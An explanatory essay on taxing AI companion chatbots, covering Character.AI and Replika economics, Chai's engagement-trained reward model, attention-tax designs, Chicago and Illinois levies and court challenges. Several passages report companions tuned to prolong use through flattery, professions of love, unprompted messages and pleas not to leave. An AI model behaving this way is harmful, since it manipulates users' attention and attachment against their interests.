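# Would a Pigouvian levy on AI companion products make them pay their social costs, and what would it have to measure?

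## AI companions, how they earn money, and what a Pigouvian levy is

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for a continuing personal relationship, as a friend, a partner or a fictional character they are fond of, rather than to get a task done. Companies build some chatbots only for this purpose, but people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT this way. Many companion products earn more the longer people use them. Critics say long use has costs, to users and the people around them, that prices don't include. Economists' standard remedy for such costs is a Pigouvian levy, a tax on each unit of an activity equal to the unpriced cost of one more unit. No government appears to charge such a levy on AI companions or to be considering a formal proposal for one. Whether one could work depends on how these products make money and what exactly would be taxed.

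### The products and the people who use them

Character.AI, the best-known companion product, lets users write characters and then talk to them. Two former Google researchers founded the company in 2021, and by May 2026 its users had made more than eighteen million characters (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining companion chatbot*). Luka launched Replika, a more intimate product, in 2017, after the company's founder had trained a model on the messages of a friend who had died. Sacra's investment-research report *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue* estimates that Replika had roughly 2 million monthly users in early 2024, about a tenth as many as Character.AI.

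The category has no clear boundary, because general assistants can also serve as companions. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI all have companion features, according to a commentary from the think tank Brookings, *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025). When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company brought it back for paying users (Claypool, *Counterfeit Companionship*, 2026, written for the campaign group Public Citizen). By June 2026 the ChatGPT app had passed one billion monthly users, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower, cited in TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). If slightly more than 1% of them used it for companionship, they would outnumber all of Character.AI's users.

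Surveys of teenagers differ, probably for the same reason. Brookings cites one in which 15% used chatbots for companionship. Claypool cites another in which nearly three-quarters of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion product at least once.

The latest figures for time spent on an AI companion come from the bankruptcy case that Character.AI's parent company filed in October 2026 (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). Its chief executive declared under oath that the platform had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, notes that the declaration does not specify whether this average dates from before or after the company began shutting under-18s out of open-ended chats in October 2025. An earlier chief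 executive gave figures of 80 minutes and 20 million users. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* compares the 80 minutes with 95 for TikTok and 70 for Instagram. Even for the best-documented companion product, then, one reported average is 50% higher than the other, though both exceed the figure for Instagram.

The platform will probably survive the bankruptcy. A buyer has bid over $32 million and intends to keep the platform running without the accounts of under-18s, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A court hearing on the sale is due on 7 and 8 December.

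### Where the money comes from

Companion apps are still a small business. Appfigures, a firm that tracks app stores, counted 337 of them earning revenue in mid-2025 and put consumer spending on them at $82 million for the first half of that year. A year later, the romantic and adult apps alone took in $162.8 million in six months, according to Rijo's explainer. The companies earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, each of which depends in a different way on engagement (how much and how often people use the product).

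A subscription usually costs the same however much the subscriber chats. Character.AI charges $9.99 a month, so an extra hour from a subscriber brings in nothing directly. Engagement raises revenue indirectly, by turning free users into subscribers and keeping subscribers from cancelling. Fortune (2023) reported that when Character.AI introduced its subscription in May 2023, the benefits included skipping the waiting screens of an overloaded service. This benefit is most useful to frequent users. Replika reserves voice calls, roleplay and relationship modes for subscribers, so users pay for a closer relationship with their companion. Fewer than 5% of companion users subscribe, so companies can earn money from the rest only in other ways.

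In-app purchases are one-time payments inside the app, such as for extra messages or a gift for the character. Income from messages rises almost in proportion to use. Use raises income from gifts and outfits less directly, by building attachment, since few people buy gifts for a character they have just met. The market totals combine these payments with subscriptions, so their share is hard to determine.

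Advertising ties revenue most closely to time spent, because a longer conversation has room for more adverts. *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (Belgroun, Michel and Gandon, 2025) argues that social media firms, which sell attention, have a clear incentive to collect as much of it as possible. Character.AI began showing adverts in mid-2025. They brought in about $0.5 million that July and about $2.5 million in August 2026, when subscriptions brought in the other $2.8 million of its revenue. That mix is unusual. Moore (2026), in *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, a report for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, finds that essentially all consumer AI revenue so far has come from subscriptions or usage charges. Moore thinks that this has held back adoption and that the industry may need the older model of earning from users indirectly. Several advertising firms already place adverts inside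 chatbot conversations.

Engagement also attracts investors. When Andreessen Horowitz (2023) explained its investment in Character.AI, it cited the "whopping two hours per day" that the average user spent there. The company had almost no revenue at the time.

None of this makes long use profitable. Unlike a feed of other people's videos, a chatbot has to compute every reply afresh, so costs rise with every conversation (PYMNTS, *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship*, 2026). Character.AI was losing $8–9 million a month on operations, and Rijo's report on the declaration puts computing at 45% of costs. On those figures, computing alone cost about $6 million a month, more than the company's revenue. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the filings describe the business as unsustainable even without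 its legal bills. Other companies earn far more per user. Wrtn, a South Korean maker of character-story apps, earns about $17 a month per user, as Osawa reported for The Information, while Character.AI's revenue works out to 44 cents.

A company in Character.AI's position has reasons both to shorten conversations and to lengthen them. Which reason is stronger depends on how much of its money comes from adverts, subscription renewals and investors hoping for future returns. A levy would strengthen one of those reasons.

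### How a company tunes a chatbot for engagement

The most explicit published method for making companion chatbots more engaging comes from Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, March 2023) describes how the team started with GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters, which is small by present standards. They trained it further on novels and other literature, because they had found that ordinary dialogue led to bland replies. They then trained a much smaller reward model to estimate how likely a user was to keep chatting after a given reply. Nobody had to grade replies by hand, because the app's logs already recorded which ones users had answered and which had come just before they left. In the live app, the chatbot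 drafted four replies to each message, and the user saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

In tests on live users, a reward model trained on 24 million logged replies made conversations about 50% longer than they were without it, and the best result was a 70% increase. A thirty-day trial on new users then compared training targets. A reward model that predicted only whether the conversation would continue lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised the number of users still active on day 30 by 12.1%. When the model also had to predict whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another, conversations lengthened by only 16.8%, but day-30 retention rose by 30.3%. Longer conversations and higher retention are therefore related but distinct goals. Irvine and colleagues describe retention as the "overall metric that commercial entities will often aim to optimise".

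Drafting sixteen replies instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but each doubling of the drafts also doubled the computing bill, so the team stayed with four.

This is a company's account of its own product, and a few of the numbers are still placeholders. In its experiment, the company measured how long people stayed and whether they came back, but not whether the product left them better off.

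It is less clear what companies have done since, because most of the evidence comes from litigants and critics. Court documents from December 2024, summarised by Rijo, list features that made Character.AI's bots seem human: typing indicators, "um" and "uh", and pauses like those of someone composing a message. Brookings adds flattery, professions of love and constant messages to the user. These accounts describe how the products behave, which doesn't establish what the companies trained them to maximise. According to Koebler, Character.AI was also cutting the quality of its product by 2026 to save money, so engagement was not the engineers' only concern.

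### Pigou's argument

Arthur Cecil Pigou, a Cambridge economist, set out the case for corrective taxes in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). A business decides how much to produce by comparing the revenue from one more unit with its own cost of making that unit. If production also harms other people, as a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, the business will produce too much because it leaves that harm out of the comparison. A tax on each unit, equal to the harm that unit causes, adds the harm to the business's own costs. The business can still produce as much as it likes if it pays the tax.

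*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists three purposes a tax on AI can have: to correct a harmful activity by pricing it, to share costs and gains more evenly, and to pay for oversight. Only the first is Pigouvian. A tax that raised a lot of money from companion companies without changing anyone's behaviour might still be a good tax, but it would have failed as a Pigouvian levy.

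The calculation can include two kinds of unpriced cost. An external cost falls on someone other than the user or the company, such as a partner who gets less of the user's company or a public health service that treats the consequences. An internality falls on users who fail to weigh it when they decide, such as someone who means to chat for ten minutes, stays until two in the morning and regrets it at work. The literature often conflates the two. Belgroun and colleagues, for example, count the poor sleep of heavy screen users as an externality. Strictly, it is an internality if those users misjudged it, and not an unpriced cost at all if they foresaw it and thought the evening worth it. The difference matters because a tax on external costs charges people for what they do to others, while a tax on internalities rests on the view that they have misjudged their own interests.

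This gives the formula:

levy = social marginal cost − private marginal cost, both at the efficient quantity

Private marginal cost is what one more unit of use costs those who decide on it. Social marginal cost is private marginal cost plus the unit's unpriced harm, which is the sum of its external cost and its internality. The efficient quantity is the amount of use at which the value of one more unit equals its social marginal cost.

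To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that a user who already spends h hours a day with a companion values additional time at 3 − h dollars an hour. That value starts at $3 and falls to zero at three hours. Each hour costs the provider $0.50 and does $0.50 of harm to other people. If the provider sells hours at cost, the user stops when 3 − h = 0.50, at 2.5 hours. Including the harm, an hour costs society $1.00, so the efficient amount of use is 2 hours, where 3 − h = 1.00. The last half-hour is worth $0.375 to the user but costs society $0.50. A levy of $0.50 an hour raises the price to $1.00, so the user stops at 2 hours and society gains the difference, $0.125 per user per day.

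The gain is small beside the sums that change hands. The user is $1.125 a day worse off, from paying more and chatting less. The treasury collects $1.00, and the people who bore the harm are spared $0.25 of it. They still bear the other $1.00, because the levy removes only the hours that are not worth their full cost. (The prices are far from life. If all of Character.AI's monthly users really spent two hours a day there, the company was earning under one cent per hour.)

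A Pigouvian levy equals the harm from one more hour at the efficient quantity, which differs from the harm at current use if harm grows with use. Suppose each further hour does 0.25 × h dollars of harm, where h is the number of hours used, instead of a flat $0.50. Without a levy the user still chats for 2.5 hours, and a regulator would measure harm there at $0.625 an hour. The efficient amount is still 2 hours, where harm is $0.50 an hour. A levy of $0.625 would cut use to 1.875 hours, which is too little. The right rate therefore depends on harm at a level of use that nobody has yet observed.

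To set such a levy on AI companions, a government would need to define a harm, a rate and a base. The harm must be a cost that changes with some activity and that no price already covers. The rate is the charge for each additional unit of that activity. The base is the quantity taxed, which Faivre and Cen argue should be measurable and matched to the harm. In their data centre example, a tax on electricity rewards the owner for using less of it, while a tax on reserved capacity rewards steadier demand. Chai's trial suggests that the choice of base could also affect which companions are taxed most. A levy on conversation length would have fallen most heavily on the chatbot tuned only to keep people talking, while a levy on return visits would have fallen most heavily on the one that brought the most people back a month later.

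## The case for taxing time spent

Advocates of an attention tax have made a more detailed case for taxing time than for any other tax base. They had social media in mind, where most users pay nothing and every extra minute gives the company more advertising to sell. In *To Curb Online Harm to Children, Tax Amplification*, the philosopher Popa-Wyatt (2026) describes how the software picks whichever post or video is most likely to keep the user there, without accounting for what that time costs users, parents, schools and health services. Chai's reward model, which chose the reply most likely to keep a user chatting, left out the same costs. If companies design their products to increase time spent, a tax on time applies directly to what they are trying to increase.

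The legal scholar Newman (2026) argues in *Attention Capitalism*, a paper first circulated in 2019, that competition makes the problem worse. The more attention companies take, the more valuable the remainder becomes, and the harder each company tries to get it. Matthew Yglesias makes the related point, in a column carried by TribLive, that a monopolist typically restricts output to raise prices, whereas online content is overabundant and usually free. A tax would at least put a price on that content.

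### Attention as a commons

Belgroun and colleagues explain the overuse by treating attention as a commons, like a shared pasture. Economists call a resource a commons if it is rivalrous, meaning that what one party takes is lost to the others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep the takers out. Attention is plainly rivalrous, since an hour spent on one app can't be spent on anything else. Belgroun and colleagues concede that it is less clearly non-excludable, because people can choose to read a book instead. But they argue that people often can't choose, because a notification is hard to ignore in much the same way as someone shouting next to you.

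Apps compete for a user's evening much as herders compete for a shared pasture, where each herder gains the full value of one more animal but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing. An app that tries to take up less of the evening may lose that time to its rivals, so no company has much reason to go first. A tax on time spent that applies to every app gives each company a reason to cut back.

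The commons argument is most convincing for interruptions and weaker for an app that someone opens on purpose. A levy doesn't depend on that argument, because Pigou's requires only a cost that no price covers. Belgroun and colleagues list many such costs, from poor sleep to political polarisation, although much of the health evidence they cite is correlational. They answer those who would wait for better evidence by citing the writer James Williams, who likened such caution to checking that an advancing army has bullets in its guns. His comparison is a reason to act early, but it doesn't help set a rate.

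They also offer a precedent in the noise tax that airlines pay at a number of French airports, which funds measures against the noise. The cases are similar because companies can use up both silence and attention without buying them.

### Who buys and sells attention

Belgroun and colleagues use a supply and demand diagram to show what the tax would do. Platforms supply attention, which they have gathered from their users, and advertisers buy it. The diagram has three curves:

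- **Private marginal benefit** is what one more unit of attention is worth to advertisers. It falls as they buy more.
- **Private marginal cost** is what it costs platforms to capture one more unit. Serving another user costs a social network almost nothing, but Belgroun and colleagues expect this cost to rise as the market fills up, because people have only so many hours.
- **Social marginal cost** adds the unpriced harm, so it lies above the platforms' own cost.

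Without a tax, advertisers buy attention up to the point where their marginal benefit equals the platforms' marginal private cost. The Pigouvian tax, with advertisers as the customers, equals the gap between marginal social and private cost at the quantity where advertisers' marginal benefit equals marginal social cost. Advertisers then buy less attention at a higher price.

In Newman's terms, users produce attention and advertisers consume it, so a tax on consuming attention would fall on advertisers rather than users, who are on neither side of this market. Newman contrasts this with an earlier "attention tax", which Andrew Kortina and Namrata Patel proposed in 2018 to discourage unproductive leisure. Their tax would most naturally have fallen on users, and they thought it had no political future. Belgroun and colleagues are less sure who would bear their own tax, since that depends on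 how strongly platforms and advertisers respond to a change in price. They leave that question to further research.

American tax law currently favours advertising, according to Newman. Companies deduct the full cost of advertising in the year they buy it, even though adverts can build up a brand for years, but they have to spread the cost of research over time. Google and Meta collect no sales tax on the adverts they sell. Newman would cut back the deduction and could add an excise tax on sales of attention, at a rate well above ordinary state sales taxes, which run from 2.9% to 7.25%. Newman compares it with cigarette taxes, which make up $2.94 of an average $8.00 pack. The cigarette figure indicates how heavily governments have been willing to tax a harmful product, but it is not an estimate of the harm done by an advert. A tax on advertising sales would also track revenue more closely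 than time spent, since a platform that sold the same hour at twice the price would owe twice the tax.

The tax scholar Kathleen DeLaney Thomas starts from the same view of the exchange but would tax the time users spend. Her abstract, in TaxProf Blog's *Thomas Presents “Taxing Attention” Today At Columbia* (2025), describes users as selling their attention to a platform in return for its services. Much of the earlier work treated data as the thing sold, but tax authorities struggled to value or locate that data. Selling attention is just selling time, which tax law has long covered. According to Narotzki, in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, Thomas proposes a Pigouvian tax on platforms tied to the time people spend on social media, and discusses an excise tax as a more practical alternative.

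### A charge above a daily threshold

The most exact design comes from Carnovale and Ramirez (2022), in *Online Platforms & Mental Health*, a paper on video games, online pornography and social media. They think the main problem is "induced overuse", so they would leave moderate use untaxed and charge the company only for the time each user spends beyond a threshold. Belgroun and colleagues give the formula as follows:

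T = Σ t(xᵢ), added up over all users from i = 1 to N

t(xᵢ) = 0 if xᵢ < x̄

t(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ − x̄) if xᵢ ≥ x̄

T is the total tax the company owes, and N is the number of its users in the country or region that levies the tax. For each user i, xᵢ is the time that user spent on the product, for instance in a day, and t(xᵢ) is the charge for that user. The threshold, x̄, is the same for everyone. The function f converts a user's excess time, xᵢ − x̄, into an amount of money that rises as the excess grows.

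Suppose the threshold is 60 minutes a day and the rate is $0.01 for each minute above it. A company has three users:

| Minutes used | Minutes above 60 | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | $0.00 |
| 90 | 30 | $0.30 |
| 180 | 120 | $1.20 |
| **Total: 300** | **150** | **$1.50** |

A flat tax of half a cent per minute would also raise $1.50 here, but it would give the company different incentives. Under the threshold design, the company saves nothing by losing the first user and $0.30 by getting the third to leave half an hour earlier. It can also extend the first user's half-hour to an hour untaxed. If all three users spent 100 minutes each, the tax would fall to $1.20 for the same total time. The design therefore targets long individual use, which makes sense if harm begins only after the first hour. Carnovale and Ramirez expect companies to respond by, for example, no longer sending notifications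 to people close to the threshold.

Belgroun and colleagues would add a second charge, for notifications above a daily threshold. If the first five were free and each further one cost the company $0.02, a user who received twelve would add $0.14 to the company's bill. They argue that notifications break people's concentration, a harm that time spent hardly measures. Someone can glance at a phone forty times a day and still spend very little time on any one app.

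The threshold formula's weakness as a Pigouvian levy is its rate. Carnovale and Ramirez thought it too difficult to put a monetary value on harm to mental health, so they tied the charge to the revenue that an additional unit of time brings in from the average user. If the charge equals that revenue, the company earns nothing from minutes above the threshold and loses its direct reason to prolong them. A Pigouvian levy would instead equal the harm done by the extra time, which can be much more or less than the revenue. Suppose an extra hour earns a company $0.10 and does $0.50 of harm. A $0.10 charge would leave the company indifferent to that hour, while a $0.50 charge would give it a reason to prevent the hour. If the harm were only $0.02, the revenue-based charge would be five times too high and would discourage some worthwhile use.

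A regulator could work out such a rate from a company's accounts without first putting a monetary value on an hour of loneliness or lost sleep. Belgroun and colleagues defend this kind of approximation by pointing to carbon taxes, which many countries charge even though the damage from emissions is hard to value.

### Companions without advertisers

Most of this reasoning assumes that an advertiser buys the user's attention. Character.AI has such buyers, but Replika's users pay for the conversation themselves. The Pigouvian formula still works for Replika because the user can replace the advertiser as the customer, as in the earlier worked example. But there would be no sale of attention to tax, and Thomas's description of users who pay with their time does not fit subscribers who pay money.

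Free users are a harder case. Newman argues in *Antitrust in Attention Markets* that a free version with no outside adverts is still an advert for the paid version. On that view, a companion company is its own advertiser, and free users give it their attention in exchange for the service. This is a fair description of a business in which so few users subscribe. But because free users pay no money, only a charge on the minutes they spend would reach them.

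A rate based on revenue would also fail, because an extra hour of use by a subscriber brings in nothing directly, so the rate would be zero for some of the most devoted users. A regulator could count the renewals that longer use leads to, but these would be hard to estimate, since conversation length and retention did not rise in step in Chai's trial.

Even on products with adverts, a levy set to cancel the advertising revenue from each minute would be tiny. If all 12 million of Character.AI's monthly users spent two hours a day on the platform, its $2.5 million of monthly advertising revenue came to about 0.006 cents a minute. At that rate, the 180-minute user in the table would cost the company about 0.7 cents a day instead of $1.20. Computing already cost the company more than twice that rate per minute, so if it still wanted long conversations, it must have been hoping for subscriptions,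 loyalty or investment, and the levy would not change those motives.

A time tax on companions would therefore need a rate based on harm, and Carnovale and Ramirez designed their formula to avoid needing such a rate. Even then, the tax might not raise the price users pay for each hour. If the subscription stays at a flat monthly fee, the next hour is still free, and the tax shortens conversations only if the company changes the product or starts to charge by use.

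The notification surcharge applies more easily to companion products. A message that a companion sends unprompted, perhaps to say that it misses the user, takes attention the user didn't offer, whether or not they subscribe. The commons argument is also most convincing for these messages.

### How much time, and on which products

Proponents of a time threshold have found little guidance on where to set it for adults. Belgroun and colleagues cite American advice that children aged two to five be limited to about an hour of non-educational screen time on weekdays. They also cite a general recommendation of two hours or less a day of screen time at home, excluding work and homework. Both limits cover all screens, so neither sets a share for a single app.

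Figures Popa-Wyatt quotes from the World Happiness Report 2026 might support a 60-minute limit. Young people who use social media for less than an hour a day rate their lives highest, and the average for under-25s is two and a half hours. This comparison can't establish that shorter use made them happier.

A 60-minute threshold would apply to a lot of ordinary use. TikTok's users average 137 minutes a day, up from 27 in 2019, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The average Character.AI user would exceed the threshold by 20 or 60 minutes, depending on which of the company's two averages is right.

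Minutes above a threshold also differ from the minutes that people regret. Brookings' *Digital addiction* reports an experiment in which self-control problems accounted for 48 minutes of social media use a day, or 31% of the total, which implies an average of about 155 minutes. For someone at that average, a 60-minute threshold would tax 95 minutes, about twice as many as self-control problems explain. For 22% of the participants, those problems explained less than ten minutes a day.

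The proponents are also unsure which products to include. Belgroun and colleagues point out that an hour of a good course on YouTube may benefit someone more than an hour of short videos. The value of time with a companion also varies, since one user may be practising for a job interview while another is putting off sleep.

Albrecht, Krafft and colleagues (2023), in the Hertie School paper *Digital addiction by design*, focus on what EU law calls very large online platforms, which have more than 45 million monthly users in the Union. People spend most of their online time on a few of these platforms, and large companies can better afford to comply. As Belgroun and colleagues summarise the proposal, a platform would come under the new rules if its average daily use and the daily use of its most active 20% of users were too high. These metrics would determine which platforms to regulate, but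 not how much they should pay.

This test would miss most companion products. Even Character.AI has too few users worldwide to qualify. ChatGPT has far more, but the metrics would make its companionship use hard to detect among all its other uses. If 1% of its users treated it as a companion, and all of them were among the most active fifth, they would still make up only 5% of that group.

Belgroun and colleagues recognise that a small platform could pay nothing however manipulative it was, so they propose to combine size with other indicators in an Attention Harvesting Scale. It would grade every digital product that makes its money by harvesting attention, perhaps on four levels like those of the EU's AI Act, which run from minimal to unacceptable risk. The grade would then help determine the tax. They have not yet chosen the indicators or their weights, but in the same paper they propose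 a consumer label, graded from A to E, that suggests what the indicators might include. On this label, autoplay, unsolicited notifications and emotional manipulation would lower a product's grade, and limits on session length would raise it. If the scale used similar indicators, a companion that pleaded with users not to leave could get a bad grade even if they stayed only ten minutes, so the tax would no longer depend purely on time.

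Finally, Carnovale and Ramirez worry that companies might split one product into several to stay below a threshold. Under the formula, a company would owe nothing for a user who spent an hour on each of its three apps, but $1.20 for a user who spent three hours on one app. They find some consolation in the fact that switching apps gives people a natural point to stop. Splitting would probably help a companion company less than a video platform, since a user attached to one character has little reason to talk to another.

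## The case for taxing what companies already count: revenue, users and tokens

A tax on long use requires a record of every user's minutes, a threshold and an estimate of harm. Some economists and lawmakers would rather start from figures that companies already keep. Companies report revenue in their accounts, count users for investors and advertisers, and meter tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) argues more generally that a different rate for each AI service may be best in theory, but governments can only charge taxes they can enforce.

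A levy on these figures can also start quickly. On 19 December 2025, Chicago's city council passed a charge per social media user, which took effect on 1 January. But each figure is a proxy for the harm, which governments tax because it is easier to measure, and it is useful only if it rises and falls with the harm.

### Advertising revenue

In 2021 the Nobel-winning economist Paul Romer proposed a federal tax on the revenue companies earn from digital adverts in the United States. He chose revenue because it can be assigned to the places where the people who see the adverts live. Profit also depends on costs, which a multinational can book wherever that lowers its tax bill. Romer's *FAQs on Targeted Digital Ad Tax* gives the example of a company that earns $100 million from adverts in the United States. If 7% of the people who see them live in New York, that state could tax $7 million of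 the revenue.

A revenue tax applies even to companies that make no profit. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are unprofitable. Character.AI would also have owed nothing under a profits tax, because it was losing money.

Romer's rate is zero on the first $5 billion of revenue a year, 5% in the next bracket, and more than 70% above $60 billion. A company that earned $60 billion would owe about $22 billion. If it split into two equal companies, together they would owe about $10 billion. If it replaced its adverts with subscriptions, it would owe nothing. Romer hopes that companies will avoid the tax in one of these ways, which is why the top rate is so high. A schedule with a top rate of 50% could also collect $22 billion, but splitting the company would then save $7.5 billion instead of $12 billion.

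In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, the economists Acemoglu and Johnson propose a simpler tax, a flat 50% of digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. Romer worries mainly about the political power of the largest platforms, while Acemoglu and Johnson object to the business model, because a company that sells adverts has to keep people engaged, and outrage and envy do that well. Their threshold is a tenth of Romer's because they think smaller platforms can do the same damage. They exempt subscriptions because they expect a company funded by them to depend on the "sustained quality of content and user experience".

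Romer has called the advertising tax "pigovian", according to Free Press' *Local Laws Are 'Laboratories' for Taxing Big Tech* (2021). The term fits only loosely, because Romer, Acemoglu and Johnson chose rates that would make a business model unattractive, and none of them estimated the harm an advert does.

Neither tax would collect anything from a companion company that earns its money from subscriptions, such as Replika's maker, however long its users chatted. Character.AI runs adverts, but at their August 2026 pace they bring in only about $30 million a year, which is about a seventeenth of Acemoglu and Johnson's threshold and less than a hundredth of Romer's.

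The taxes would affect companions mainly through the large companies that also offer them. Acemoglu and Johnson name Meta and Snapchat among their targets, and both have chatbots with companion features. These companies would pay tax on all their advertising, so time spent with Snapchat's My AI would raise its tax only if it led to more adverts. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026, so its advertising revenue could also pass $500 million, though its subscription income would stay exempt.

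A bigger doubt is whether a companion company that switched to subscriptions would do less harm. It would have one less reason to prolong conversations, but it would depend more on renewals, and subscribers renew because they are attached. Since conversation length and retention can diverge, as they did in Chai's trial, an advertising tax could shorten conversations while giving companies more reason to make their companions hard to leave. Whether that would reduce harm depends on whether the harm comes from time spent talking to the companion or from dependence on it.

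Chicago already has a tax that discourages people from buying subscriptions, which Acemoglu and Johnson's tax would encourage companies to sell. The city taxes leased software and counts paid ChatGPT subscriptions as leases, according to *Chicago starts taxing ChatGPT, artificial intelligence* by the Illinois Policy Institute, a free-market advocacy group. The rate was 9% when that article was published, and the City of Chicago's *Revenue Ordinance* raises it from 11% to 15%. If the city treats companion subscriptions the same way, the tax adds $1.50 to Character.AI's monthly price of $9.99. Users can avoid it by switching to the free version, which needs adverts.

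### Charges per user

Chicago's Social Media Amusement Tax applies to any business that collects data on more than 100,000 Chicago residents in a year. The business pays 50 cents a month for each resident above the first 100,000, counting each person only once a month. The tax's stated purpose is to raise revenue, although the ordinance reserves the money for a mental and behavioural health fund.

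The city expects the tax to raise $48.6 million in 2026, according to a WTTW News (2026) article on the mayor's proposed budget. It first forecast $31 million, according to EY's *Chicago's new social media amusement tax is effective January 1, 2026* (2026). At $6 per user per year, $48.6 million implies about 8.1 million taxable users in a city of about 2.7 million people, so the average resident must be counted by about three companies.

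Illinois will start a similar fee on 1 January 2027. EisnerAmper's *Illinois Enacts Statewide Social Media Platform Fee* (2026) sets out the monthly rates, which rise with the size of the platform:

| Illinois users | Fee per user per month |
|---|---|
| First 100,000 | $0.00 |
| Next 400,000 | $0.10 |
| Next 500,000 | $0.25 |
| Above 1,000,000 | $0.50 |

The state law doesn't stop cities from charging their own fees, so one more Chicago user could cost the largest platforms a dollar a month.

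None of these charges depends on how much anyone uses the product. Suppose one person uses a companion app for five minutes a month and another uses it for five hours a day, or 9,000 minutes in a 30-day month. Under Chicago's rate, the company owes 50 cents a month for each of them. That is 10 cents a minute for the first person and less than 0.006 cents a minute for the second. After a user's first visit of the month, further use adds nothing to the company's tax, so the charge gives the company no reason to limit anyone's time on the app.

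A per-user charge gives a company a reason to have fewer users, and the company would save most by losing those who bring in the least money. For Character.AI, a 50-cent charge would exceed the 44 cents the average user brings in each month. The company could respond by shutting out people who rarely visit or by trying harder to turn them into subscribers. The charge would have little effect on Wrtn, which earns about $17 per user.

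A Pigouvian tax could sensibly be charged per user if each user suffered about the same harm however much they used the product. That might be roughly true of lost privacy, and Chicago's ordinance ties its tax to the collection of personal data. A per-user charge is poorly suited to harms such as lost sleep or neglected friends, which vary with use.

### Chatbots under the new laws

Lawmakers wrote these taxes for social media, but Chicago's definition could include some chatbots. It covers websites and apps on which people "view, share, and otherwise engage with images, videos, and audio", and it lists artificial intelligence among the formats. It might cover a companion that sends pictures or takes voice calls, as Replika does, because it doesn't require that other users made the content. It doesn't seem to cover a companion that only exchanges text.

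Two of the ordinance's exclusions could also matter to chatbot companies. One is for streaming services, games and websites whose content doesn't come from users and whose interactive features are incidental. Replika could show that its users didn't write the content, but conversation isn't incidental to a companion. Character.AI would have difficulty with both conditions, since its users write the characters. The other exclusion is for cloud computing and similar software leases. Because the city already taxes paid ChatGPT as leased software, OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers ChatGPT. If a court agreed and applied the exclusion to the free version too, neither tax would cover free users, since a lease tax is charged on the price. In February 2026 the city's finance department was still writing guidance on the ordinance, according to EY.

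Smaller companies may have too few users to owe the tax. Chicago has about 0.8% of the American population. Even if all 12 million of Character.AI's monthly users lived in the United States and were spread evenly across it, only about 96,000 would be Chicagoans, and the company would owe nothing for that month.

Illinois has a narrower definition, which Avalara's *Illinois budget bill taxes digital ads, social media* (2026) quotes in full. A platform must let people open accounts to create, share and view user-generated content, and let users make content that others can view. It must also serve primarily as a medium for users to interact with content from other users. Replika fails this test because its conversations are private, and ChatGPT almost certainly fails it too.

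It is less clear whether Character.AI counts as a platform. Its users mostly talk to characters that other users wrote, but the company's model writes the replies. Grant Thornton's *Illinois enacts taxes on digital markets, social media, digital assets* raises similar doubts about video game shops with busy comment sections, and notes that the law doesn't define "user". If Character.AI did count, and again assuming all its users are American, it would have about 450,000 users in Illinois and owe about $35,000 a month, less than 1% of its revenue.

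The same Illinois law introduces a 10% tax on receipts from targeted advertising, meaning automated adverts that use personal information about the viewer. It applies to providers with more than $1 million a year in such receipts from Illinois. The tax covers adverts in websites and apps generally, including social networks and chatbots. It would presumably cover an advert that drew on what a user had told a companion about a divorce, but not one shown to every user.

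This tax would also be small for a company of Character.AI's size. If all its advertising were targeted and all its revenue came from the United States, Illinois's share would be about $1.1 million a year and the tax about $110,000. Grant Thornton adds that the tax might fall on whichever firm sold the service to the advertiser, which may not be the company that runs the app.

### The court challenges

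NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, sued Chicago in March 2026. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes four claims, and opponents of a levy on companions would probably raise two of them as well.

One argument rests on the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a 1998 federal law that bars states and cities from imposing "discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce". A tax on an online service violates the act unless the same government also taxes similar services offline, and Chicago's tax applies only online. NetChoice also quotes a sponsor of the act saying it protects services with no offline equivalent. In 2013 the Illinois Supreme Court used the act to strike down a state law that treated online advertising more harshly than offline advertising.

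A city or state that taxed AI companions would have to name an offline service that it taxed in the same way, and it is hard to think of one. It might instead argue that its levy falls outside the act's definition of a tax, which covers charges made to raise revenue for the government. Chicago could hardly argue this, because its ordinance says the tax has no purpose other than raising revenue. A city or state might have a better case if its levy were meant only to change behaviour, but the levy would still raise money, so a court might not accept the distinction. Congress could avoid the problem, since the act doesn't restrict federal taxes. Romer proposes a federal tax and compares it to the excise tax on tanning salons.

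NetChoice's free speech claim would also apply to a tax passed by Congress. The US Supreme Court has repeatedly struck down taxes that singled out parts of the press. NetChoice argues that social media companies also express themselves when they select and arrange what users see, and that Chicago discriminates by content when it exempts "bona fide" news sites. If courts treat a chatbot's replies as protected speech, a levy on companions could face the same challenge. Many people use one chatbot for both homework and company, so a tax office would have to separate the two by what the conversations are about. A tax on every chatbot would avoid that distinction, but it would also tax a great deal of harmless use.

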